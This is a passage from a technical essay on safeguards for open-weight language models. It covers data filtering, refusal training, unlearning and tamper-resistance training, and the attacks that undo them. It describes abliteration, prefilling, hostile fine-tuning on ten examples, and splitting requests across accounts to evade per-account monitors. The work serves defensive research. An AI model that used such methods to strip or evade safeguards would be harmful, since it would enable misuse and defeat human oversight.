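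or one in a thousand. Someone who copies the weights leaves the classifier and the monitoring behind, and the chance rises to 0.1. Abliteration, if it works completely, takes it to 1. The attacker's chance has grown a hundredfold and then a thousandfold, although the model knows exactly what it knew before.

This product leaves out data filtering because filtering affects how useful an answer is, not whether the model gives one. If filtering leaves the model able to answer only three in ten of these requests usefully, the chance of a useful answer after abliteration is 0.3 instead of 1.

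Even a success rate of one in a thousand may be too high when people can try again. With 1,000 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If refusals are the only control left on a copy, seven tries are enough for a better than even chance of success.

A hosted service can make repeated tries difficult by closing accounts, which isn't possible when someone runs a private copy. Suppose the monitoring team notices four in five dangerous attempts and closes an account the first time it notices one, whether or not the model refused. An account then lasts about 1.25 tries on average, and its owner has roughly a 1 in 800 chance of succeeding before it closes. Making 1,000 tries would take about 800 accounts, and account checks are meant to stop anyone from opening that many.

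### Causes that the layers share

All these products assume that the layers fail independently, and that is the least believable part of the calculation. Suppose one dangerous request in a hundred has some feature that defeats all three layers together. The hosted figure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

which is eleven times higher. Improving a single layer now hardly helps. If the developer halves the classifier's miss rate, the total falls only from about 0.0110 to 0.0105.

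Shared causes of this kind are easy to find. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past refusals by breaking a harmful request into steps, and that the same trick works on classifiers made by prompting a language model. If the users also spread the steps over several accounts, a monitor that examines one account at a time will probably miss them. When the classifier is a second copy of the model it checks, both are likely to misread the same request.

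Other industries try to separate safety equipment from whatever might fail along with it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the ATLAS detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a dedicated safety system that can shut equipment down independently of routine control. It also describes a 2008 accident at CERN, in which an electrical fault in the accelerator released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was well above the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Since CERN made this error despite having detailed physical models, a developer's guess of 0.01 for shared causes deserves much less trust.

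Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the general argument with ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, this happens one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai then judge which of seven conditions under which techniques might fail affect each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended.

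The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice also have the most failure conditions in common, sharing five of the seven. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another trains it on ratings by an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. One shared condition, which matters particularly after a handover, is that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated areas. All three techniques work through the same weights, so one fine-tune could damage them all, even though a developer might count them as three layers.

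Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as free of two weaknesses that their text says it may have. They left out monitoring and other checks on a finished system, so their results cannot be used to get a figure for the three layers of the example model. However, their argument about correlation does not depend on those judgements, and it implies that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest.

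That advice also applies to controls for published weights. Suppose hostile fine-tuning removes the model's refusals completely. It would probably remove a second kind of refusal training too, leaving the chance of failure at 1. DNA screening that misses three dangerous orders in ten is a mediocre control by itself, but it would reduce that chance to 0.3 for attackers who have to order DNA, because changing the weights does not affect how the supplier checks its orders.

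### When the attacker chooses

Even with a good estimate of the shared causes, the arithmetic can mislead, because a miss rate is an average over a set of test requests. If the model wrongly answers 100 of 1,000 test requests, someone who picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of an answer, but someone who knows which 100 work will almost always get one and can post them online for others. An attacker's tries also aren't independent, because a wording that failed once will often fail again, and a thoughtful attacker learns from each refusal what to change.

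Attackers also look for the weakest layer. On a hosted service they have to get past every layer, so they may work on them one at a time, and a layer with a known weakness doesn't stop them, however low its average miss rate. If they can get the same knowledge by another route, they can avoid most of the layers. Suppose the example model is available as a hosted service with a miss rate of 0.001, as official weights with a miss rate of 0.1, and as a stripped copy with a miss rate of 1. The layers' miss rates multiply along each route, but a capable attacker will use the stripped copy. Strengthening the hosted classifier wouldn't prevent this, and an average over all users would hide it because most people would still use the service.

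The products are more reliable for accidents than for misuse. A visitor who idly asks the travel company's chatbot a dangerous question has not searched for a wording that works, so an average over realistic questions is a reasonable guide. For misuse, the calculation still shows which layers a handover removes, but its result is not a probability of harm.

### The limits that developers state

Safety engineers distinguish the risk before any safety measures from the residual risk that remains after them. According to the MIRI essay, a well-run refinery tolerates very roughly a one in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard kills one worker, and NASA's limit is a one in 270 chance per mission that the crew dies. The author knew of no major AI developer that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk. He thinks advanced AI is very likely to cause human extinction. Many people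 dispute that forecast, but they can still want to see such an estimate.

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 51 or 54 per cent (the study gives both figures), which suggests that much of the shortfall is a matter of choice.

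The criteria most relevant to choosing controls concern pairs of thresholds: a framework should require a model's safeguards to reach a certain measured level of effectiveness if the model reaches a certain measured level of risk. The safeguard threshold, which is close to what a food producer calls a critical limit, could be that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. None of the twelve companies scored above 10 per cent for stating measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse. Eight scored 10 per cent or less for numerical risk thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful.

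Some developers do state numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI development refers to a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind ties the protection of its weights to security levels defined by the research institute RAND, and is one of only two companies to score above zero for numerical limits on weight security. These examples suggest that developers could state more numbers, though numbers are easier to choose for security or speed than for how a model behaves under attack.

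Stelling and colleagues scored what each framework promises, so a company can lose marks for good practice it has not written down, or gain them for a promise it does not keep. A badly chosen limit can score as well as a good one. The study used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which carried out the study, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both major developers of open-weight models, had no framework to score.

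Technical reports on open-weight models provide little evidence about whether safety controls survive tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported tests on a tampered version of its model, gpt-oss. None of the documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it, but downstream users cannot rely on unpublished tests.

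For the example model, a usable limit might be that it gives helpful answers to no more than 5 of 500 dangerous requests after 1,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. These numbers are invented, and the developer would have to show that meeting them makes a difference to a real attacker, but an outsider could check whether the model had met them. Stated limits are beginning to matter in law because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation, and it would be hard to show that a company had exceeded a limit it never stated.

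## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering is the only weight control considered so far that hostile fine-tuning weakens rather than removes. It resembles inherently safer design, specifically the practice of keeping less of a dangerous material on site, while refusal training is more like leaving the material in place and guarding it.

Filtering lasts longer than training a finished model to withhold what it knows, because that later training shifts the weights only slightly and leaves most of what encodes the knowledge unchanged. Someone who wants the knowledge back only has to reverse that small shift, and may not need any hazardous text to do it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and a leading post-training defence soon stopped working. Models that had never seen the hazardous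 documents did no better on hazardous questions after the same fine-tuning. To teach such a model the hazardous knowledge, an attacker has to find the missing documents and train on enough of them.

### Two filters and a 10,000-step attack

The researchers, mainly from the non-profit group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used more scientific papers and question-and-answer text in a finishing phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens. They tried to keep out weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for the real hazard.

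Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.6 per cent of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training set. This check took almost no computation. In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents classified the rest. Building and running both stages took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model.

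The "strong" filter discarded every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in the finishing phase. The "weak" filter was identical in pretraining, but in the finishing phase it let the classifier keep flagged documents, so it discarded only 4.96 per cent. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking to copies of it. Circuit breaking is a post-training defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

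Models can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of weapons-related biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

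| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (chance: 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, harder version (chance: 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version of the benchmark. On the ordinary version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Filtering hardly changed their other abilities. Even the unfiltered model knew little, because the researchers had trained it only until it passed 50 per cent on the full benchmark. The experiment therefore can't show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a far more capable model.

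The researchers tested how long the filtered models' ignorance lasts by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers on the target subjects, including papers that experts had used to write the exam questions. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Earlier post-training defences had generally failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end.

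The attack was small, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be scarcer, since the WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That cost would stop the lone microbiologist in the hazard worksheet, who has under $1,000, but not a well-funded group, which might then publish its fine-tuned copy.

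The set-up also favoured the filter in one respect, because the keyword list came from the same collection of papers as the exam. A developer screening for a real hazard does not know in advance what an attacker will ask.

The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately wrong biology papers. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

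### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each. They call this a reduction of 33 per cent because they count only the part of the score above random guessing:

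(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

By the same formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 per cent of the lead in the ordinary multiple-choice test, and the weak filter removed 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in the model's harmless abilities at the setting they chose. They did not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge, so their result is evidence that a filter can work on a hosted model, but little evidence about what happens after the model is handed over.

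The researchers tried six classifiers and tested five of them on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. They measured F1, which combines recall (the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches) with precision (the share of caught documents that really are hazardous). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what counts as harmful, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole training set. But a model trained on data filtered by the two in succession scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A high score on a labelled sample is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work unless the sample resembles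 the documents being filtered.

### Does filtering hold in larger models?

Training the example model would take about 450 times as much computation as training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Two studies from 2026 help with the extrapolation because they trained models of increasing size and looked for a trend, although none of those models had more than 6.9 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered either whole documents or single tokens, which lets a model learn from the harmless parts of a page without learning from the medical words in it. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computation used to train the largest document-filtered model to predict medical text equally badly, and about 1/7,000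 of that used for the largest token-filtered model. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though with only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They suggest that most of what a small model can do with a virology paper comes from its general command of language, which filtering doesn't remove. A larger model learns more virology, so filtering takes away more of its ability.

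The evidence on resistance to attack is less encouraging. Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning on medical text a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a well-known unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien's team had reported an advantage of more than ten times for document filtering. The results aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien's team measured how far a fixed attack got rather than how much fine-tuning it took to catch up completely, and the two studies compared filtering with different defences. Still, a developer who filters whole documents shouldn't count on a tenfold margin. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training. The finding that filtering improves with scale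 is therefore better supported for what a model lacks at release than for how long that gap lasts under fine-tuning.

### Modules that stay behind at release

Filtering the training data produces a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge, but a developer may want to offer that knowledge to customers it trusts. Roland and colleagues propose a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which gathers each hazardous subject in a removable part of the model. Every layer gets a few small extra blocks, one per subject. Training on ordinary text updates the shared weights as usual. Training on virology text always updates the virology blocks, but updates the shared weights on only some of the text. After training, the developer can delete the virology blocks, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

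The researchers tested block deletion on an 800-million-parameter model with four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting blocks worked about as well as filtering the data, and a single training run allowed all 16 combinations of subjects to keep or delete. The deleted knowledge also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered knowledge did, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers expect a larger attack to recover part of the deleted knowledge.

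GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the GRAM model with its blocks removed predicted hazardous text as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent, because the filter had let the unlabelled hazardous documents through. Once a block has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology documents too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports the same effect for a related method, tested on Wikipedia's biology articles.

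For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the block from the file, because anyone with the complete file could switch it back on. Roland and colleagues could restore a capability to its full level by raising the block's contribution from zero to one. A simpler method is to train the main model on filtered data, teach the hazardous subject to a low-rank adapter, and publish only the main model. In their tests, this matched GRAM for one subject at a time but performed worse with several adapters at once and with missing labels.

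Neither arrangement has a track record in a frontier model. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied the method to any production model and may never do so. No one yet knows whether the separation survives post-training.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous documents supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making it harder for a model to use the abstract, but none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers add that someone who already has the right document may gain little from a model that repeats it. That argument is reasonable for single facts but less reassuring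 for a capable model that can combine fifty papers into a plan, which the experiment did not test.

The most discouraging case comes from a model in public use. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), as quoted by Fortune (2025), that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But according to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's own researchers found the filtering ineffective in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The filter may have been too narrow or missed too much, or the model may have been capable enough to fill the gaps. Outsiders can't tell which, because developers rarely report how much data they removed or how they checked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI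 had other grounds for releasing the model, including tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful content removed, and those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can become abusive, or willing to help with a crime, without precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has built durable safeguards for whole fields but not for some niche scientific topics. Neighbouring topics may supply much of what the filter removed.

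Filtering is harder still for cyberattacks, since the code that teaches someone to find a weakness in a program also teaches them to repair it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. GRAM's cybersecurity block does not resolve it, because the researchers trained the block on research papers and measured only how well the model predicted more such papers. A model that predicts them badly may still be good at breaking into computers. In the hazard worksheet, filtering is therefore a plausible control for the first row, on biological weapons, and an unproven one for the second, on cyberattacks.

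Larger models may learn more from the documents that a filter misses. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the tokens, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. They warn that the favourable trend with size could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples. Their labels also came from models far more capable than those they were training, which a frontier developer doesn't have. Kyle O'Brien, joint first author of the *Deep Ignorance* study, has written on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. Measurements on models of up to 5 billion parameters show no reversal, but they are too limited to rule one out for a model twenty times that size.

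### Running the filter as a critical control point

As a critical control point, filtering needs a critical limit, monitoring and a corrective action. Recall is the obvious quantity to limit, and it looks different as a count. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98.2 per cent on a labelled sample. The researchers ran it over 409,935,485 pretraining documents. Suppose 1 per cent of these, or 4.1 million, really concerned the target subjects, which is close to the 0.94 per cent that a more selective version of the filter removed. The list would then miss

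4.1 million × (1 − 0.982) ≈ 74,000 documents

or three times as many as the attackers used for fine-tuning. Most would be web pages with much less in them than a research paper, and the filtered models stayed near chance on the harder test anyway. A count of missed documents therefore doesn't reveal whether a model will learn the hazard. For that, the developer has to train a trial model.

Precision measured on a labelled sample can also mislead, because it depends on how much of the sample is hazardous. The list's precision was 44 per cent on a sample that was more than a third hazardous. In the pretraining data, the list flagged 34.5 million documents. If 4 million of them were hazardous, its precision there was only about 12 per cent, and the model could harmlessly have learned from the other 30 million. A developer can estimate the real figure by reading a random selection of the documents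 the filter removed. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents their filter had flagged and found them correctly flagged, but such a check cannot detect hazardous documents that the filter missed.

For the example model, the developer could begin validation by training several trial models of 6.9 billion parameters, each costing about a 450th as much as the full run. It would filter their training data at different levels of recall, attack each model by fine-tuning, and find the lowest recall at which the model still resists. Suppose that is 99 per cent. To test whether the filter reaches that level, experts collect 3,000 documents known to be hazardous, in the languages and formats of the training data. A filter with exactly 99 per cent recall would miss 30 of them on average, and the chance of its missing 20 or fewer would be below one in twenty. If the developer's filter misses no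 more than 20, its recall on documents of this kind is very probably above 99 per cent. The 99 per cent threshold remains provisional, because a larger model may learn from fewer hazardous documents.

The developer can then monitor the filter during use. It might divide its 17 billion documents into 1,700 batches of 10 million and add 300 known hazardous documents to each, marked so that a program deletes them afterwards whatever the filter decides. Each batch needs new planted documents that resemble the rest of the batch, because the same 300 would give the same result every time. O'Brien's team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to train its classifier, and the developer could produce the planted documents in the same way. With a recall of 99.5 per cent, the filter misses one or two per batch. If six or more misses count as a failure, the developer can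 expect about eight false alarms over the whole run, while a batch in which recall had dropped to 95 per cent would almost always fail. The developer should also track the share of documents removed from each batch, since a sudden fall may mean that the filter is missing a kind of hazardous document that nobody thought to plant.

When a batch fails before training, the developer holds it back, finds the cause, and filters it again along with every batch since the last one that passed. At the speed reported in *Deep Ignorance*, refiltering each batch would take two to three days on one chip, or less than an hour on 80. If the filter has to change, the developer must validate it again. If nobody can find the cause, leaving the batch out removes only 1/1,700 of the data.

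A failure takes far more computing to fix if it is discovered after the model has trained on the batch. The developer can retrain from a copy of the weights saved before the bad batch. If the batch went in 60 per cent of the way through, repeating the rest takes 320 of the 800 chip-years in the original run. Unlearning takes less computing, but the developer is then relying again on the knowledge staying suppressed. A small lapse may have made no difference, so the developer can first attack the finished model as it attacked the trial models. If the model fails that test, the developer can either retrain it or keep it as a hosted service.

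A regulator or customer cannot tell from the finished weights whether the filter ran on every batch. They need the developer's records of the filter's version, its threshold, and the result for each batch. A regulator could also supply its own planted documents, which the developer hasn't seen and so can't have tuned the filter to catch.

The filter also collects in one place the documents an attacker would need to teach the model the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed. A developer should delete its own collection or guard it as closely as its unreleased weights.

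## Safety training and training against tampering

Filtering leaves a model with plenty of knowledge that could do harm, particularly about cyberattacks, so developers also train the finished model to withhold it.

### What refusal training changes

In the simplest form of refusal training, the model learns to imitate written refusals of dangerous requests. In preference training, the developer pairs a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Both methods can work without erasing the knowledge behind the harmful answer. The model only has to detect a dangerous request and open with something like "I can't help with that", since the rest of a refusal usually follows from its first words.

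Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces while processing text. Subtracting that direction is enough to stop a model refusing. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this suggests that safety training creates a few localised patterns and does not reorganise the model deeply. That would explain why a little further training can undo it.

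In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how little fine-tuning it takes to undo a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each training set had 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other dangerous requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers graded most harmful.

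| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

With ten examples, the attack on Llama took five training steps, and the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The examples didn't overlap with the test requests, so the models had become compliant in general rather than just memorising some harmful answers.

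The training data need not be harmful. Ten innocuous examples that taught the models to be absolutely obedient raised the rates to 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent for Llama. Even Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. The travel company's accident was of this kind. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, generally did more damage.

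A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the data, but OpenAI's checks at the time did not stop any of these attacks. When GPT-4 inspected the data, it flagged all 100 harmful examples but none of the ten about obedience. Mixing in safety data worked better. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. A host can require this mixture, and the travel company might well accept it, but someone with a private copy can leave the refusals out.

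Both models are old, and developers have since put much work into safety training, but Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the best ordinary methods.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that had never trained on the hazardous data. Practical methods start from a finished model and adjust it with two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on subjects to keep. RMU, a leading method, trains the model so that text on the hazardous subject disrupts its activations. NPO uses correct answers on that subject as examples of what the model should not write.

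Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether the knowledge was really gone. They applied RMU, NPO and a form of refusal training to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, and then tried to recover its knowledge of hazardous biology. They again measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a model could not score badly by refusing. Zephyr scored 64.4 per cent without any protection.

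| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling an internal direction | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

These attacks could not have taught the model much hazardous biology, because the ten training examples came from the collection of harmless text and the other attacks involved no training. The knowledge must therefore have survived unlearning, which had mainly hidden it. After training on 1,000 harmless examples, all three protected models fully recovered the knowledge.

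RMU hid the knowledge better than refusal training from a technique that reads a model's likely answer from its intermediate layers. Most of the attacks recovered less knowledge after NPO, but NPO also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by six points, compared with one point for RMU. RMU's designers claimed protection only against people without access to the weights. It may still be useful for a hosted model, though the optimised text shows that it can fail there too.

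### Training against simulated attacks

If a few steps of fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, a developer can try to train the model so that those steps fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It works in five stages:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training.
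2. In an inner loop, a program copies the current weights and attacks the copy by fine-tuning it on hazardous data for 64 steps.
3. The program measures how unsafe the attacked copy is and calculates which small change to the copy's weights would make it safer.
4. In the outer loop, it makes that change to the original weights, along with a second change that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.
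5. It discards the copy and starts again with another attack. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers repeated this 750 times.

Suppose one weight is 5.0 and the simulated attack moves it to 4.8. If the attacked copy would be slightly safer at 4.81, TAR raises the original weight from 5.0 to 5.01. This is an approximation, because the same attack would take a slightly different path from the new starting point. Tracing all 64 steps exactly would require far more computation.

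In slightly simplified notation, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[T(A(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

where

- θ is the complete set of weights that the developer will publish.
- A is a simulated attack, drawn at random from a collection, and A(θ) is the set of weights after that attack.
- T is the tamper-resistance loss, a number that is low when the attacked model is still safe on a set of hazardous texts.
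- E is the average over the attacks and texts.
- R is the retain loss, which is low when the unattacked model still does well on ordinary text.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two goals. For biology, the researchers used 4 and 1.

The retain loss has two parts:

R(θ) = E[P(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²]

Here x is a piece of ordinary text and E is the average over such texts. P measures how badly the model predicts x, h is the model's activations on x, and θ₀ is the weights after the first stage. The squared double bars are the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The second part therefore penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently from how it did after the first stage.

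The choice of T mattered a great deal. When the researchers chose T to make the attacked copy as bad as possible at predicting hazardous text, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many possible next words. For refusals, T is low when the attacked copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

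Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. An unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent on hazardous biology. RMU lowered this to 31.2 per cent, but the average rose to 64.9 per cent after the attacks. With TAR, the score was 28.1 per cent before the attacks and averaged only 35.2 per cent afterwards. TAR also resisted the attacks in chemistry and cybersecurity, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. It improved refusals much less. After the attacks, models gave harmful answers to 63.9 per cent of dangerous requests with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training.

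The researchers acknowledged that TAR was weaker against low-rank adapters and against some learning rates not used in its training. They thought later work could easily fix these weaknesses.

### Noise and self-destruction

Representation noising, proposed by Domenic Rosati and others in *Representation Noising* (2024), is meant to remove information about harmful text from a model's activations without simulating attacks. The training aims to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, keep it good at harmless tasks, and push its activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer. An attacker who fine-tunes the model should then have little structure left to build on. The method depends on examples of the harm, and *Representation Noising* found that the number of examples had a major effect on how well it worked.

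Another defense is a self-destructing model, which becomes useless when somebody trains it to do harm. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a recent version called SEAM. Training moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces error on the training data. SEAM arranges the weights so that moving them to reduce error on harmful text increases error on harmless text. For example, lowering one weight by 0.1 might reduce the error on harmful text by 0.2 and raise the error on harmless text by 0.3. An attacker who keeps lowering that weight gets a model that is more likely to attempt harmful tasks but worse at all tasks.

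In theory this property is attractive because the attacker loses something with every step. However, it protects only against attacks that follow that direction, and some attacks do not involve training.

### What other teams found

When other teams test them, the best of these defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues report that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

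More recent comparisons fit that estimate or fall below it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to relearn hazardous biology. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model's score rose only from 29.0 to 30.7 per cent after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it reached 60.9 per cent after about 126 steps, and at ten times the lowest rate it needed about 66 steps. Representation noising and RMU each failed in 30 to 40 steps at those two higher rates. TAR therefore took two to four times as many steps to undo as ordinary unlearning, but an attacker could remove most of the benefit by raising the learning rate.

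Rosati works on rival defences and so has an interest in the comparison, but his own method, representation noising, did no better than RMU. TAR did worse still in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a competing method called PATCHER. After one hostile fine-tune, a small model with TAR gave harmful answers to 91.2 per cent of the requests in a standard test, against 56.0 per cent for a model with plain safety training. People who design a competing method have little reason to make TAR perform as well as it can, and TAR may suit some models better than others.

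Kuo and colleagues got a more favourable result. Hostile fine-tuning succeeded on 50.4 per cent of requests with TAR and 76.6 per cent without it, even though they had simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps in training. SEAM barely helped, lowering the rate only to 73.4 per cent. The evidence for TAR is therefore mixed, but no outside test has shown the near-complete protection its designers measured.

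### Attacks that need no training

These defences were built to resist fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that need fewer resources, abliteration and prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Across models of different sizes and three sets of dangerous requests, they report that the attacks' success rate rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. The table gives their figures for the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after abliteration.

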